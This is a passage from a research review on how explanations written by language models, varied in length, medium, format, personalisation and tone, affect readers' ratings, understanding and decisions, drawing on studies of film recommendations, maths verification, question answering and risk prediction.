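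### Fuller text or better prose

Language models make it easy to produce a fuller explanation, but they usually improve the prose at the same time. Albert, Balfroid and colleagues (2024), in *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations*, ran a pilot study with 25 AI researchers at a workshop. The researchers compared three explanations of a film recommendation:

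| Version | Facts supplied | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Template | One or a few links between films | Fixed |
| Rephrased template | The template's text | Language model |
| Written from the graph | A network of facts about the films | Language model |

In the paper's example, the template recommends one of the *Hunger Games* films because it is from the 2010s, like *A Quiet Place*. The network contains over a dozen facts, including that the film is a sequel.

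Participants rated the version the model wrote from the network highest on the seven aims. They preferred it mainly because it was more detailed and more pleasant to read. These two advantages are confounded because no version gave all the network's facts in the template's stiff prose. A reader who liked the model's text might have been equally happy with a plain list of the same facts, or with a smoother sentence about the 2010s.

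The rephrased template should help to separate the effect of detail from that of fluency, because the model received no extra facts for it. However, Albert and colleagues observed that the models often added details. Most seemed correct, but nobody had verified them. A rephrased explanation could therefore be fuller as well as more fluent. The network also supplied better reasons as well as more of them, since being a sequel is a more convincing reason to recommend a film than coming from the same decade as another one. Albert and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for firm conclusions and that participants' ratings varied widely.

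In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), 99 people made 495 comparisons between model-written and human-written explanations of health claims. They preferred the model's text 308 times for clarity, 307 for giving the necessary information and 306 for persuasiveness. These totals are so close that many readers may have formed one overall impression and used it to answer all three questions. If so, their separate answers don't show whether they were responding to clarity or to information.

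### More words, on screen and in speech

Records of real conversations offer some evidence about length and detail separately. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined how students responded to an AI tutor's answers. Each additional 100 words in an answer was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, which would reduce an even chance to about 44%. It was also associated with about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. However, answers that elaborated in concrete terms were associated with better understanding, even after controlling for length.

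Nobody assigned the answer lengths, however, so students with harder problems may have received longer answers. The results suggest that useful detail and extra words can have opposite effects, but only an experiment could confirm this.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) directly varied the length of explanations and whether people read or heard them. The experiment used a system that answers factual questions from Wikipedia. Each participant decided whether to accept or reject 40 answers, about half of which were wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

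The supporting evidence was either one sentence from Wikipedia or the whole passage around it. Listeners could also get a denser sentence, written by a person, which packed in more of the passage without taking longer to say. Everyone who got evidence also learned how confident the system was. Two further groups of listeners heard only the answer, or the answer with the confidence figure. There were 75 people in each group, and the table shows how often they decided correctly:

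| Support for the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence figure | 68.1% | not tested |
| One sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Denser sentence | 71.3% | not tested |
| Whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

In speech, the single sentence worked significantly better than the whole passage, which took 30 to 40 seconds to hear. On screen, the passage did slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p < 0.4). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that longer explanations are better on screen. It does give good evidence that the effect of length depends on the medium, for which the two differences have to be compared:

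(77.6 − 74.7) − (70.4 − 75.6) = 8.1 points

The p-value reported for the difference between the spoken versions implies a standard error of at most about 2 points. If the on-screen difference has a similar standard error, the 8.1-point gap between the two differences has a standard error of about 2.9 and a p-value of roughly .005. A likely reason for the gap is that readers can skip ahead or go back, while listeners have to follow at the speaker's pace.

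Cutting words isn't always enough to make an explanation help listeners. The denser sentence lasted about 15 seconds, the same as the plain sentence, but did not help listeners significantly more than the confidence figure alone. Listeners also complained more often that it was long. González and colleagues suggest that packing more information into the same time puts more strain on working memory.

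At least 80% of participants found the responses helpful in every group that got a confidence figure or evidence, with little difference between the groups, so helpfulness ratings alone would not have revealed most of these findings. Opinions on length differed more. Nearly 65% of those who heard the whole passage found it too long, while over 85% of those who read it thought the length was right.

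The explanations probably looked more useful in the study than they would in practice, because González and colleagues removed questions where the system was right but the evidence didn't support its answer. Even so, some of the evidence misled people. For example, the system answered a question about the patron saint of adoptive parents with Saint Anthony of Padua, and quoted a sentence about his life that didn't mention adoption. Such plausible but irrelevant evidence accounted for 60 to 65% of participants' errors.

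Programmers may also prefer longer explanations without working fastest with them. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared standard error messages with two model-written styles. Experts rated the wordier "contingent" style best on almost every measure, but participants as a whole fixed errors fastest with the "pragmatic" style. The differences in time were not significant, and novices made only five to seven successful fixes with each style, so a larger test is needed to establish whether style affects speed.

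### School mathematics in four formats

Experiments on format can compare the same reasoning in different arrangements. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, presented solutions to school mathematics problems in four ways:

- ordinary text that sets out the solution step by step
- interactive text that reveals one highlighted step at a time
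- interactive pseudo-code, which looks like a short computer program and shows how each value changes
- an interactive graph, with boxes for the values and arrows for the operations that connect them

Zhou and colleagues controlled the content more carefully than most of the tone experiments did. A language model first labelled the facts, steps, calculations and errors in each solution. A model then put the labelled material into a fixed template for each format, which left much less room for the reasoning to change.

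The 125 participants were undergraduates at two American universities, and each used only one format. They checked ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step or a wrong unit. If they thought a solution was wrong, they also had to name the faulty step.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
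| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

People were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with ordinary text, on both measures. The verdicts are hard to interpret, though, because someone who called every solution wrong would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any of the groups. A format could therefore raise the score just by making readers more suspicious. Each person saw only one correct solution, so there is little evidence about whether the interactive formats also led people to reject sound reasoning.

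Finding the faulty step is a better test of understanding. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right at most a quarter of the time. Scores on this test were 19 points higher with the graph than with ordinary text (p < .001). Suspicion alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

The time saved was small compared with the variation within each group, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but they print the same test result for time, verdicts and faulty steps (H = 13.12, p = .004), so at least some of these are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats are safer to rely on because they have separate results.

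It is also unclear which feature helped. The interactive versions let readers move through the steps, placed the problem next to the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each variable its own colour, while the ordinary text did none of this. The three interactive formats shared most of these features, so comparing them is a better test of text against code or diagrams, and readers' verdicts did not differ significantly between them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the combination of reading aids than for diagrams.

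The graph got the highest ratings for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction, while pseudo-code got the highest for engagement. Interactive text got the highest ratings for whether participants would like to study mathematics with their format in future, even though its ratings for understanding were fairly low. Each participant used only one format, so the ratings for future use show how willing people were to use that format again, not which of the four they would choose.

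The news article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists diagnosed most accurately with step-by-step explanations. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a differential diagnosis, a format familiar to doctors that lists the possible conditions. The two formats differ in content as well as arrangement, since step-by-step reasoning argues for one condition.

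### A graph in place of twelve arguments

A system can ask several models the same question and combine their answers, but this leaves the reader with many explanations. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that merges the steps the models share into a graph. In one of the paper's examples, twelve attempts at a tax question split evenly between two answers. The graph shows that both groups start from the same facts, and that the wrong answer depends on a miscalculation that only two attempts made.

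Eighteen graduate students tried three ways of presenting such reasoning, on questions about stories, tax law and medicine. The first, the graph, showed the best-supported steps for the majority answer and for the main competing answer, with the number of attempts that included each step. The second was a vote count with all twelve attempts in full. The third was a transcript of a debate in which four models revised their answers over three rounds.

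Each student answered two comprehension questions about every problem. They had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and where the two sides diverged.

| | Graph | Vote count and attempts | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct comprehension answers | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| Median time per problem | 3.4 min | 5.1 min | 4.4 min |
| Median effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |

The students understood the reasoning about equally well in every format, but found the graph less work. Its advantage over the vote count was significant for effort (p = .015) and just short of significance for time (p = .06). For future use, 14 of the 18 students chose the graph. Anyone who looked only at that preference might have assumed that the graph also improved understanding.

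Similar scores don't prove that comprehension was the same. Each format had only 72 comprehension answers, so the gap between 82% and 79% amounts to about two answers, and the margin of error on a difference between formats is around 13 points. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or loss from the graph.

The students who saw the graph also had much less to read, because it left out the full text of the attempts. The graph may therefore have reduced their effort by selecting steps rather than by arranging them. Much of it consisted of short labelled steps, with only a small diagram beside them. Comparing the graph with a prose summary of the same steps would show whether the diagram and labels add any benefit.

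### Lists and paragraphs

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which is mainly about length and error detection, notes that comparatively few researchers have examined format features such as paragraphs versus bullet points. Controlled experiments that present exactly the same content both ways are hard to find.

There is better evidence that people like lists. In CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, people in the United States and India praised chatbots for using short bullet points under clear headings, with bold type and plenty of white space. One American found this layout "really easy on the eyes". But the interviewees were comparing chatbots with cluttered, ad-filled websites, not with well-written paragraphs. Votes on chatbot answers also provide evidence about whether people like lists, although the answers being compared differ in many other ways.

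In *Less or More* (2025), the closest experiment to a direct test, people received recommendations on very small screens with structured explanations, unstructured ones or none. Structure made no significant difference to how well people felt they understood the AI or how satisfied they were with its explanations. These results may not apply to a page of text, because such small screens have little room for a long paragraph.

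Other changes of format have also made little difference to effort. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested three formats, including rules and a visual display, with 213 people using Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next. All three formats reduced reported mental demand compared with a baseline phase, but overall task load did not differ between them (p = .89). The graph of merged arguments, by contrast, reduced effort but also removed most of the text.

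It is hard to test lists fairly against paragraphs, because a paragraph can state how its points are connected and a list can leave this out. Suppose the bank tells its customer that a €640 payment would be normal at home but is suspicious because the shop is abroad. If a list has one bullet for the amount and another for the country, the customer may conclude that either would have been enough to stop the payment. A bullet that kept the connection would be longer and read much like the original sentence. Experimenters therefore need to test whether readers understand how the reasons are connected, as well as whether they remember each one.

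## Whether readers notice and value explanations written for them

A system can fit an explanation to a reader only if it knows something about that reader. Designers mostly rely on one of these sources:

| Source | Example | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The reader is a patient or a clinician | People in the same role want different things |
| Past behaviour | The reader has watched *Gladiator* | Watching a film is not the same as liking it |
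| Stated style preference | The reader asks for short, plain texts | People may prefer a style that doesn't help them |
| Repeated feedback | The reader says the last text was too technical | It takes several rounds, and vague complaints are hard to act on |

A reader's role is the easiest thing to find out but gives the least information. Readers may not even recognise that an explanation has been adapted to a role. When Vázquez and colleagues asked raters who each building-site explanation was for, only about half the answers were right. Adapting explanations to a reader's past behaviour requires no effort from the reader, and film recommendations are the obvious place to test this approach.

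### References to films the reader has seen

*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026) reports an experiment with 759 people in the United States. Participants ticked the films they had seen on a shortlist of ten, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended another film to each person. If they had already seen it, it was added to their viewing history and the model recommended another, up to four times. Participants rated only films they had not seen.

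Each participant was randomly assigned to get no explanations, generic ones or "contextualised" ones. For a generic explanation, the prompt just named the film. For a contextualised one, it also listed the viewing history and asked the model to show how the film appealed to it. Both had a limit of 100 words. These are the average ratings from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
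|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Usefulness for deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Contextualised explanations did best on every measure. The tests on these averages treat 2,740 ratings as independent, although they came from 759 people. In a regression that allows for repeated ratings, contextualised explanations had a clear advantage over no explanation for transparency and trust (0.42 points) and a weaker one for willingness to watch (0.28). The other two differences, about 0.17 points each, were not significant. The regression also implies that contextualised explanations scored higher than generic ones, by 0.41 points for transparency and trust and 0.51 for willingness to watch. Both gaps are about four times their likely standard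 error.

About half the advantage in willingness to watch arises because people who read generic explanations were less willing to watch the films than people who read none. Humour may be one reason, since it did badly in most of the tone experiments. In the printed examples, one generic explanation calls *Interstellar* "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", and another compares the virtual world of *Ready Player One* to a grandmother's lasagna. The contextualised versions are enthusiastic but less jokey. If these examples are typical, the two kinds of explanation differed in tone as well as in personal content.

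Feng and colleagues also did not ask people whether an explanation seemed written for them. Their closest question was whether the text helped people understand what the recommendation was based on. An explanation that lists the films behind the recommendation should score well on that question even if readers don't feel it suits them.

People who watched more films, or who already found recommender systems useful, gave higher ratings on all four measures. But the regression estimates combine all three groups of participants, so they don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that the benefits of contextualised explanations were strongest among people who were more engaged and trusted the system more.

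The same problem affects the finding that a longer viewing history improved ratings by 0.04 to 0.10 points per film. That estimate includes people whose explanations never mentioned their history, so it can't show that extra references to it help.

In follow-up interviews with 30 participants, one woman said she trusted an explanation because it mentioned other films she had seen. However, some people found certain explanations redundant or too detailed, and one man said too much could be overwhelming. This can happen with the explanation for *Ready Player One*, which mentions *The Hunger Games*, *Jumanji*, *Divergent* and *The Maze Runner* in under 100 words. Three of these are about teenagers in a brutal future society, so after the first, the others add little. Someone who had ticked many films could also see comparisons of this kind up to ten times.

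References to past films can be wrong as well as repetitive. The system had data on what people had watched but not on whether they had enjoyed it. A participant who hated *The Hunger Games* could read that a new film would suit them because it was similar. Feng and colleagues warn that such mistakes may reduce the trust that the references build.

A repeat of the experiment used 140 people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Contextualised explanations again had the highest averages, but none of their advantages over giving no explanation was significant in the regression. This is weak support for the main result, although the sample was too small for the lack of significance to count against it.

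### Favourite films that made little difference

Silva (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable Recommender Systems*, gave the model better information about taste by asking 94 people to each name three films they loved and three they disliked. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended two films and advised against two others, while a program picked two more at random from a list of popular films. GPT-3.5 wrote all the explanations, some of them generic and some "user-based", written from a prompt that included the person's likes and dislikes.

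The study measured personalisation by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, whether an explanation matched the aspects of films they liked. For the films GPT-3.5 had chosen, user-based explanations did not score significantly higher than generic ones on this measure, and they were not significantly more convincing (a difference of −0.27, p = .14). Across all the recommendations, they were no better at helping people judge whether they would like a film (−0.10, p = .37). When GPT-3.5 advised against a film, people found the generic explanations more convincing and more helpful.

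One reason may be that the generic explanations already sounded personal. Silva noticed that they often addressed the reader as "you". The question about personalisation may also have contributed, because someone who loves heist films can agree that an explanation of a heist film matches their taste even if the writer knew nothing about them. The rating depends on the film as well as the text, so we can't tell from it whether readers noticed the references to their own favourites.

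User-based explanations did seem more personal than generic ones for the randomly chosen films, and their advantage was 0.49 points larger for these films than for GPT-3.5's own choices (p < .01). The reader's taste had played no part in choosing the random films, so an explanation that linked one to the reader's favourites was unfaithful. It may have described a real similarity, but that similarity could not have been the reason for the recommendation.

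Silva tested faithfulness separately, using four other models that recommended films, songs and books. Silva used Shapley values to estimate how much each item in a user's history influenced the recommendation. These values average the effect of including an item over many combinations of the other items. A faithful explanation should mention the most influential items, but the models' explanations often didn't. Mentioning them would not have proved an explanation faithful, because a model could name the right items and still misdescribe their role. GPT-3.5, which wrote the explanations that the 94 participants read, was not among the four models, so the failures don't directly concern those explanations.

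### Why the film experiments differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and colleagues collected ratings only for unseen films, while participants in the dissertation already knew three quarters of the films GPT-3.5 recommended. User-based explanations were 0.28 points less convincing than generic ones for films people knew, but about 0.22 points more convincing, by the model's estimates, for films they didn't know. Generic explanations were also 0.41 points less helpful for unfamiliar films than for familiar ones, while user-based explanations were only 0.06 points less helpful. People learn little from a comparison with a favourite film when they already have an opinion on the film being recommended.

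The experiments also measured different things. Feng and colleagues found their largest gain in ratings in the group of questions on transparency, trust and scrutability, none of which Silva asked about. Both asked, in almost the same words, whether the explanation helped people tell how well they would like the film. Feng and colleagues put this question in the group on usefulness for deciding, where contextualised explanations beat generic ones by only 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.07 on a five-point scale. The p-value in the dissertation implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.32 to 0.12, which includes 0.07.

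The two experiments also compared personal references with different kinds of generic explanation, comic descriptions in one and texts that addressed the reader directly in the other. Both used models that are now several generations old, so newer ones may use a reader's history better. On the present evidence, references to past films help most when the recommended film is new to the reader, and they improve how well people feel they understand a recommendation more than how well they can judge the film.

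### Revising an explanation until it fits

Naming favourite films changes an explanation's content. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026), in *PONTE*, adapt its style instead. Their system explains a prediction about diabetes or loan default, using scores for how much each factor mattered and examples of changes that would have altered the result. It describes the reader's preferences with four numbers between 0 and 1:

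- **Technicality:** plain language or technical terms and figures
- **Verbosity:** terse statements or flowing prose
- **Depth:** separate facts or an account of how they interact
- **Actionability:** a diagnosis or advice on what to change

The numbers that set the target style start at values typical of a role, such as patient or clinician. A language model writes an explanation to match them, and a program checks its figures against the original data and checks that it mentions every factor that would need to change. A separate language model call scores the style. If the style is too far from the target or the text fails the program's checks, the system sends back corrections and the model tries again, up to ten times.

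The reader can then comment in ordinary language, and a model translates the comment into a change Δ between −1 and 1 for each number. The system updates the profile *s* with

new *s* = old *s* + 0.2 × Δ

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient starts with a technicality of 0.5 and complains that there are far too many figures. If the model translates this as −1, technicality falls to 0.3, and a second complaint takes it to 0.1. PONTE can therefore respond to a complaint about one aspect of a text, whereas COMPASS only learned whether people accepted or rejected the whole explanation.

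The revisions helped some models much more than others. On the diabetes data, they raised the share of GPT-OSS outputs that met the style target from 39% to 94%, but raised Kimi-k2.5's share only from 96% to 99%. However, the system measures success with the same kind of check it uses to reject failures, so repeated attempts are bound to raise the score. The score also doesn't measure whether people perceive the intended style.

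Three evaluators tried to steer the system towards the profile of an assigned character, such as a patient. They succeeded in 75% of the diabetes runs and all of the loan runs, usually after about two rounds of comments. People can therefore steer the system with ordinary language, but three evaluators are too few to show how often users in general would succeed. Even if all three had succeeded every time, that result would occur about 5% of the time in a population where 63% of people fail (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

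In a separate survey, 17 people read four explanations, each while playing an assigned role, and rated the style as low, medium or high on the four qualities. Vineis and colleagues score agreement with the target from 0 to 1, where a rating one level off counts as half right:

| Technicality | Verbosity | Actionability | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

These scores look high partly because of how the scale works. If low, medium and high were equally common targets, someone who answered "medium" every time would score 0.67. The depth score would be barely above that baseline, but the technicality score would still be good evidence that readers noticed the difference. Knowing the role may also have helped, since people expect a text for a clinician to be technical.

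Most participants found the explanations clear and satisfactory. But they all read a text written for their assigned role, so the ratings don't show whether they would have liked a generic one less. Ratings also varied with professional background. Participants from economics or finance gave lower ratings, but there were only four of them, so the difference may reflect one or two individuals.

The main problem is that the participants were playing roles, and a larger sample would make these estimates more precise without fixing that. A computer scientist playing a patient can recognise plain language but can't say whether a worried patient would rather see the figures. The survey therefore tests whether the explanations fit the instructions used to write them, not whether the intended readers would prefer them.

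### When the most popular format suits only some people

One alternative to adapting explanations to each reader is to give everyone the most popular style. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, examined how this would affect individuals. Seventeen people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it in words, with a decision tree or with a heat map of the scene. The researchers had scripted all the explanations in advance.

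After the first task, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that an irrelevant reason, as in "We should turn left because it's near noon," was the sign of a wrong suggestion. On average, they ranked explanations in words first, heat maps second and decision trees last. They also accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with words than with heat maps.

Some participants differed from the average. About 20% preferred decision trees to heat maps, the reverse of the overall ranking. Over a quarter avoided bad advice at least as well with a tree or a heat map as with words, and some did worst with the format they liked best. Giving everyone the most popular format would therefore serve some people poorly, and letting people choose their own format might too.

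Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that personalisation is crucial, but their evidence on performance is weaker than their evidence on preference. The main part of the study had nine tasks, three for each format, so a participant's best format could depend on one or two mistakes. Even if words worked best for everyone, a few people would do better with a heat map by chance. Researchers could test whether the differences are real by bringing participants back and checking whether each person's best format stays the same. Until then, the study supports letting people switch formats, but it doesn't show designers how to predict which format each person needs.

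### Giving a reader somebody else's explanation

When a reader rates a personalised explanation above a generic one, the reason may have nothing to do with the reader. Personalised texts are often longer, more concrete or more casual, and anyone might prefer them. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter can give some readers an explanation that the system wrote for somebody else. With R as the average rating,

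R(own) − R(generic) = [R(own) − R(other person's)] + [R(other person's) − R(generic)]

The first bracket is the effect of the match between text and reader, and the second is the effect of everything else that changes when the system writes for a particular person, including any harm from a poor match.

An early study of this kind with a language model concerned misinformation. In Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *MisinfoEval*, GPT-4 explained why news headlines were true or false. For the personalised versions, the prompt asked for an explanation that would appeal to a reader of a certain gender, race, age, education and political outlook. Explanations counted as matched if at least two of these five attributes fitted the person reading them, and none fitted more than three. Readers rated how helpful they were on a four-point scale:

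| Mismatched | Generic | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2.61 | 2.71 | 2.90 |

Matched explanations scored 0.19 points higher than generic ones. In the equation, the match adds 0.29 and everything else subtracts 0.10. About half the personalised explanations were mismatched, so the average for all personalised explanations was only about 2.75, hardly better than for generic ones. A system that often guesses wrongly about its readers may gain almost nothing from personalising.

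Gabriel and colleagues also report that readers of matched explanations judged headlines correctly 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a comparison group (p = .008). They describe that group as readers of mismatched explanations in one place and of non-personalised explanations in another, so it is unclear which comparison the figures reflect.

GPT-4 changed its style according to the reader. Changing "uneducated" to "educated" in the prompt raised a formality score from 78 to 96, while changing "white" to "Black" lowered it from 78 to 71. One explanation for a young, uneducated, conservative white man called him "mate". Gabriel and colleagues warn that such shifts may reflect discriminatory assumptions. The shifts also make it hard to tell whether readers valued arguments that fitted their beliefs or a familiar way of talking.

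The effect of personalisation depends on how much the reader differs from the person the text was written for. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people and GPT-4.5 wrote charity appeals for readers of a certain age, gender, religiosity and political leaning. Participants saw appeals for their own profile, generic ones and "falsely personalised" ones for an opposite profile, without knowing which was which. An opposite profile is a more extreme comparison than a randomly chosen person, but the results were still uneven. False personalisation hurt in the first experiment, and correct personalisation helped in the second. Results for advertisements were also uneven. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that matching the wording to readers' personality helped for openness but not for neuroticism.

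The cleanest use of this control changes only the order of the sentences. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) had 122 people write about four situations, such as choosing a phone plan. A program built a profile of each person by estimating how much they dwelt on price, access, availability and three other kinds of information. It then ordered six fixed sentences recommending, say, a concert, so that the topics the person had stressed most came near the beginning. For comparison, the same participants read other recommendations ordered by another person's profile, by the average profile of everyone else, or by a language model given their own profile.

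Participants read each text for as long as they liked and then answered two questions about it from memory:

| Order of sentences | Correct answers | Said the order felt natural | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 54.9% | 39.3% |
| Another person's profile | 66.0% | 27.9% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| Own profile, ordered by a language model | 73.0% | 37.7% | 45.9% |

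The facts and wording were identical, so they can't explain the 20-point gap between a reader's own order and another person's. The effect is surprisingly large for six short sentences shown for about 40 seconds, and it needs repeating with more than eight questions and with people from outside university circles. The order had no detectable effect on whether people would accept the recommendation, so they apparently understood more without being more persuaded.

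Many participants found the order the system chose for them more natural, although they did not know how it had been chosen and the text contained no sign that it was personalised. Readers can therefore benefit from personalisation without recognising it. Munduku and Negre did not ask participants whether a text seemed written for them.

### Calling a generic text personal

The opposite is also possible: people may respond to the belief that something is personal even when it isn't. To test this, an experimenter gives everybody the same generic text but tells only some of them that it is based on their answers. Any difference in ratings must come from the label:

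R(generic, labelled personal) − R(generic, no label)

Health researchers have used a version of this control, called "placebo tailoring", for over twenty years. In *Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?*, Webb (2005) sent 205 smokers either a standard booklet or one that seemed highly personalised. Some smokers first received a letter that raised their expectations of the type of booklet they would get. Those who got the seemingly personalised booklet rated it higher, felt readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting. The letter also improved ratings and readiness to quit, whichever booklet followed.

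Telling people that something is personalised can affect them even when there is no text to read. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, researchers applied painful heat to people's arms and pretended to relieve it with a machine. In the main experiment, with 85 people, those who believed that the machine was adjusted to their genes and physiology reported slightly more relief than those who were told only that it worked in general. Fake controls can have a similar effect on software users. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes a study in which buttons that supposedly regulated social media content made people feel more in control and trust the system more.

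None of these studies used machine-generated explanations, so the size of the effect for such explanations is unknown. The effect could still account for some of the results on personalised explanations. People in the COMPASS survey, for instance, knew that the second explanation followed their own choice of style. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the contextualised explanations named films that participants had just ticked, which made it obvious that the text was about them.

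Two more groups in that experiment would have helped separate the causes. One would have read a contextualised explanation based on another person's viewing history, preferably films the reader had not seen. The other would have read the generic explanation under a line saying that the system had written it for them. If the false label raised ratings as much as the real references did, the references would be working mainly as a sign of attention to the reader. If the other person's films did just as well, readers would just like comparisons with other films. The researchers would need to tell participants about the deception afterwards, as is usual in placebo studies.

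## Whether confidence and decisions follow the ratings

Some experiments have measured what readers believed after reading an explanation, or which answer or product they chose, because a reader can like an explanation without believing the answer it supports, or believe the answer without acting on it.

### Tone in three kinds of decision

In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso and colleagues tested the effect of tone on three tasks, one of which used the explanations of reoffending risk discussed earlier. Each person did only one task:

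| Task | People | Items per person | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 292 | 7 invented films | How much they wanted to watch (1 to 7) |
| Opinions | 338 | 5 disputed topics, such as school uniforms | How far they agreed (1 to 7) |
| Risk | 215 | 10 defendants | Risk of reoffending within two years (1 to 10) |

Participants rated the same items in three phases. They saw no explanation in the first phase and a neutral one in the second. In the third, they saw an explanation in a randomly assigned tone, which was neutral again for one group and formal, authoritative or humorous for three others. A fifth group got a romantic tone for films and a casual one for the other tasks. The effect of tone on a person is the average, over all the items, of

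rating in phase 3 − rating in phase 2

Tone had no significant overall effect on interest in the films (p = .18) or on the risk predictions (p = .95), but it did affect agreement with the opinions (p = .002). Every text in the opinion task argued for the proposal. The neutral versions had raised agreement on average, but the humorous versions were less persuasive and brought it back down. The change in the humorous group differed significantly from the changes in the neutral, formal and authoritative groups, which did not differ from one another.

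The jokes may also have weakened the arguments. The neutral text on student debt says that cancelling it lets graduates concentrate on their careers and contribute more to the economy. The humorous text compares cancellation to "a financial spa day", which implies that debt relief is a luxury. A supporter of debt relief would probably want to deny that. Readers who agreed less after this text may have been responding to the comparison rather than the humour.

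Tone also affected how confident people were in their opinions (p = .046) and in their risk predictions (p = .042). No two tones differed significantly in follow-up tests for either measure, so it is unclear which tone was responsible.

### What the fixed order allows

All participants read the neutral explanation before the one in their assigned tone. Okoso and colleagues chose this order to give everyone the same baseline, and they acknowledge that it could produce order and learning effects. The group that stayed with the neutral tone partly controls for this, because if people change their ratings out of boredom or after more time to think, that group should do so too.

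The neutral group was also the only group that got no new wording in the third phase. But the humorous group differed from the formal and authoritative groups too, and they did get new wording, so new wording alone can't explain the effect of humour.

The order of the versions still limits what we can conclude. Participants read the jokes just after the same argument in a serious tone, which may have made the jokes more jarring. They had also rated each item twice already, and some may have wanted to be consistent. The experiment therefore measures the effect of switching to a humorous tone once people know the reasons. A system that was humorous from the start might have a larger or smaller effect.

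Okoso and colleagues conclude that the effect of tone depends on the AI's role, which they describe as an assistant for films, a provider of second opinions for disputed topics and an expert for risk. But the tasks also differed in subject, in what people rated and in how much the explanations mattered regardless of tone. Adding the neutral explanation barely changed average interest in a film, so there was little effect for a different tone to alter.

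The results for films and opinions are also closer than the p-values suggest. The reported test statistics imply that tone accounted for about 5% of the variation in how far people's agreement moved and about 2% of the variation in their interest in films. The paper does not test whether these effects differ.

### Older readers and extroverts

The paper's abstract also states that tone influenced older people more. Okoso and colleagues tested 180 correlations between the change in ratings and age or one of five personality traits, covering five tones and six measures. Two were significant. Older people became more interested in films after reading formal descriptions (r = 0.31) and less interested after romantic ones (r = −0.31).

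The p-values for these correlations, .033 and .046, are corrected for multiple tests, but the size of the correction suggests that it covers only five tones at a time. Correcting for all 30 correlations in the film task would leave neither result significant. But the findings fit the earlier experiment on product descriptions, in which older readers liked the romantic tone less, so they are worth testing properly.

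Gender produced more significant results than age, with interactions on three of the six measures. For instance, women changed their risk predictions more than men after reading authoritative explanations. However, follow-up comparisons between men and women were not significant for any single tone.

Extroversion had no significant relationship with people's decisions, although extroverts had rated several tones more favourably in the earlier experiment. Okoso and colleagues see this as a gap between extroverts' perceptions and their decisions. The evidence is weak because only 47 people read humorous film descriptions. With that many people, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.4 or stronger.

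### Risk predictions that moved in unknown directions

Okoso and colleagues found no effect of tone on risk predictions (p = .95), but this result is hard to interpret because, for this task, they measured only the size of each change, not its direction. If the formal texts raised people's predictions by half a point and the humorous texts lowered them by half a point, the two groups would appear to have reacted identically. Opposite shifts are plausible, since one formal text described a moderate increase in risk where the humorous one described a harmless old person.

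Large shifts are unlikely, because people who reread the neutral texts changed their predictions about as much as everyone else. Smaller shifts could have gone unnoticed, but comparing the direction as well as the size of the changes in the same ratings would reveal them.

Participants' comments also suggest that an average can hide opposite reactions. Of the 135 who noticed the change in tone and gave a relevant answer, 55 said it had affected their risk predictions and 59 said it had not. One reader found the casual tone "more human and trustworthy", while another thought it inappropriate for such a serious subject.

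The explanations came with a risk score from GPT-4o that did not change with the tone. For a 28-year-old man with eight earlier offences, the score was 7 out of 10. A participant could copy this number without reading the reasons, and then tone would have no influence.

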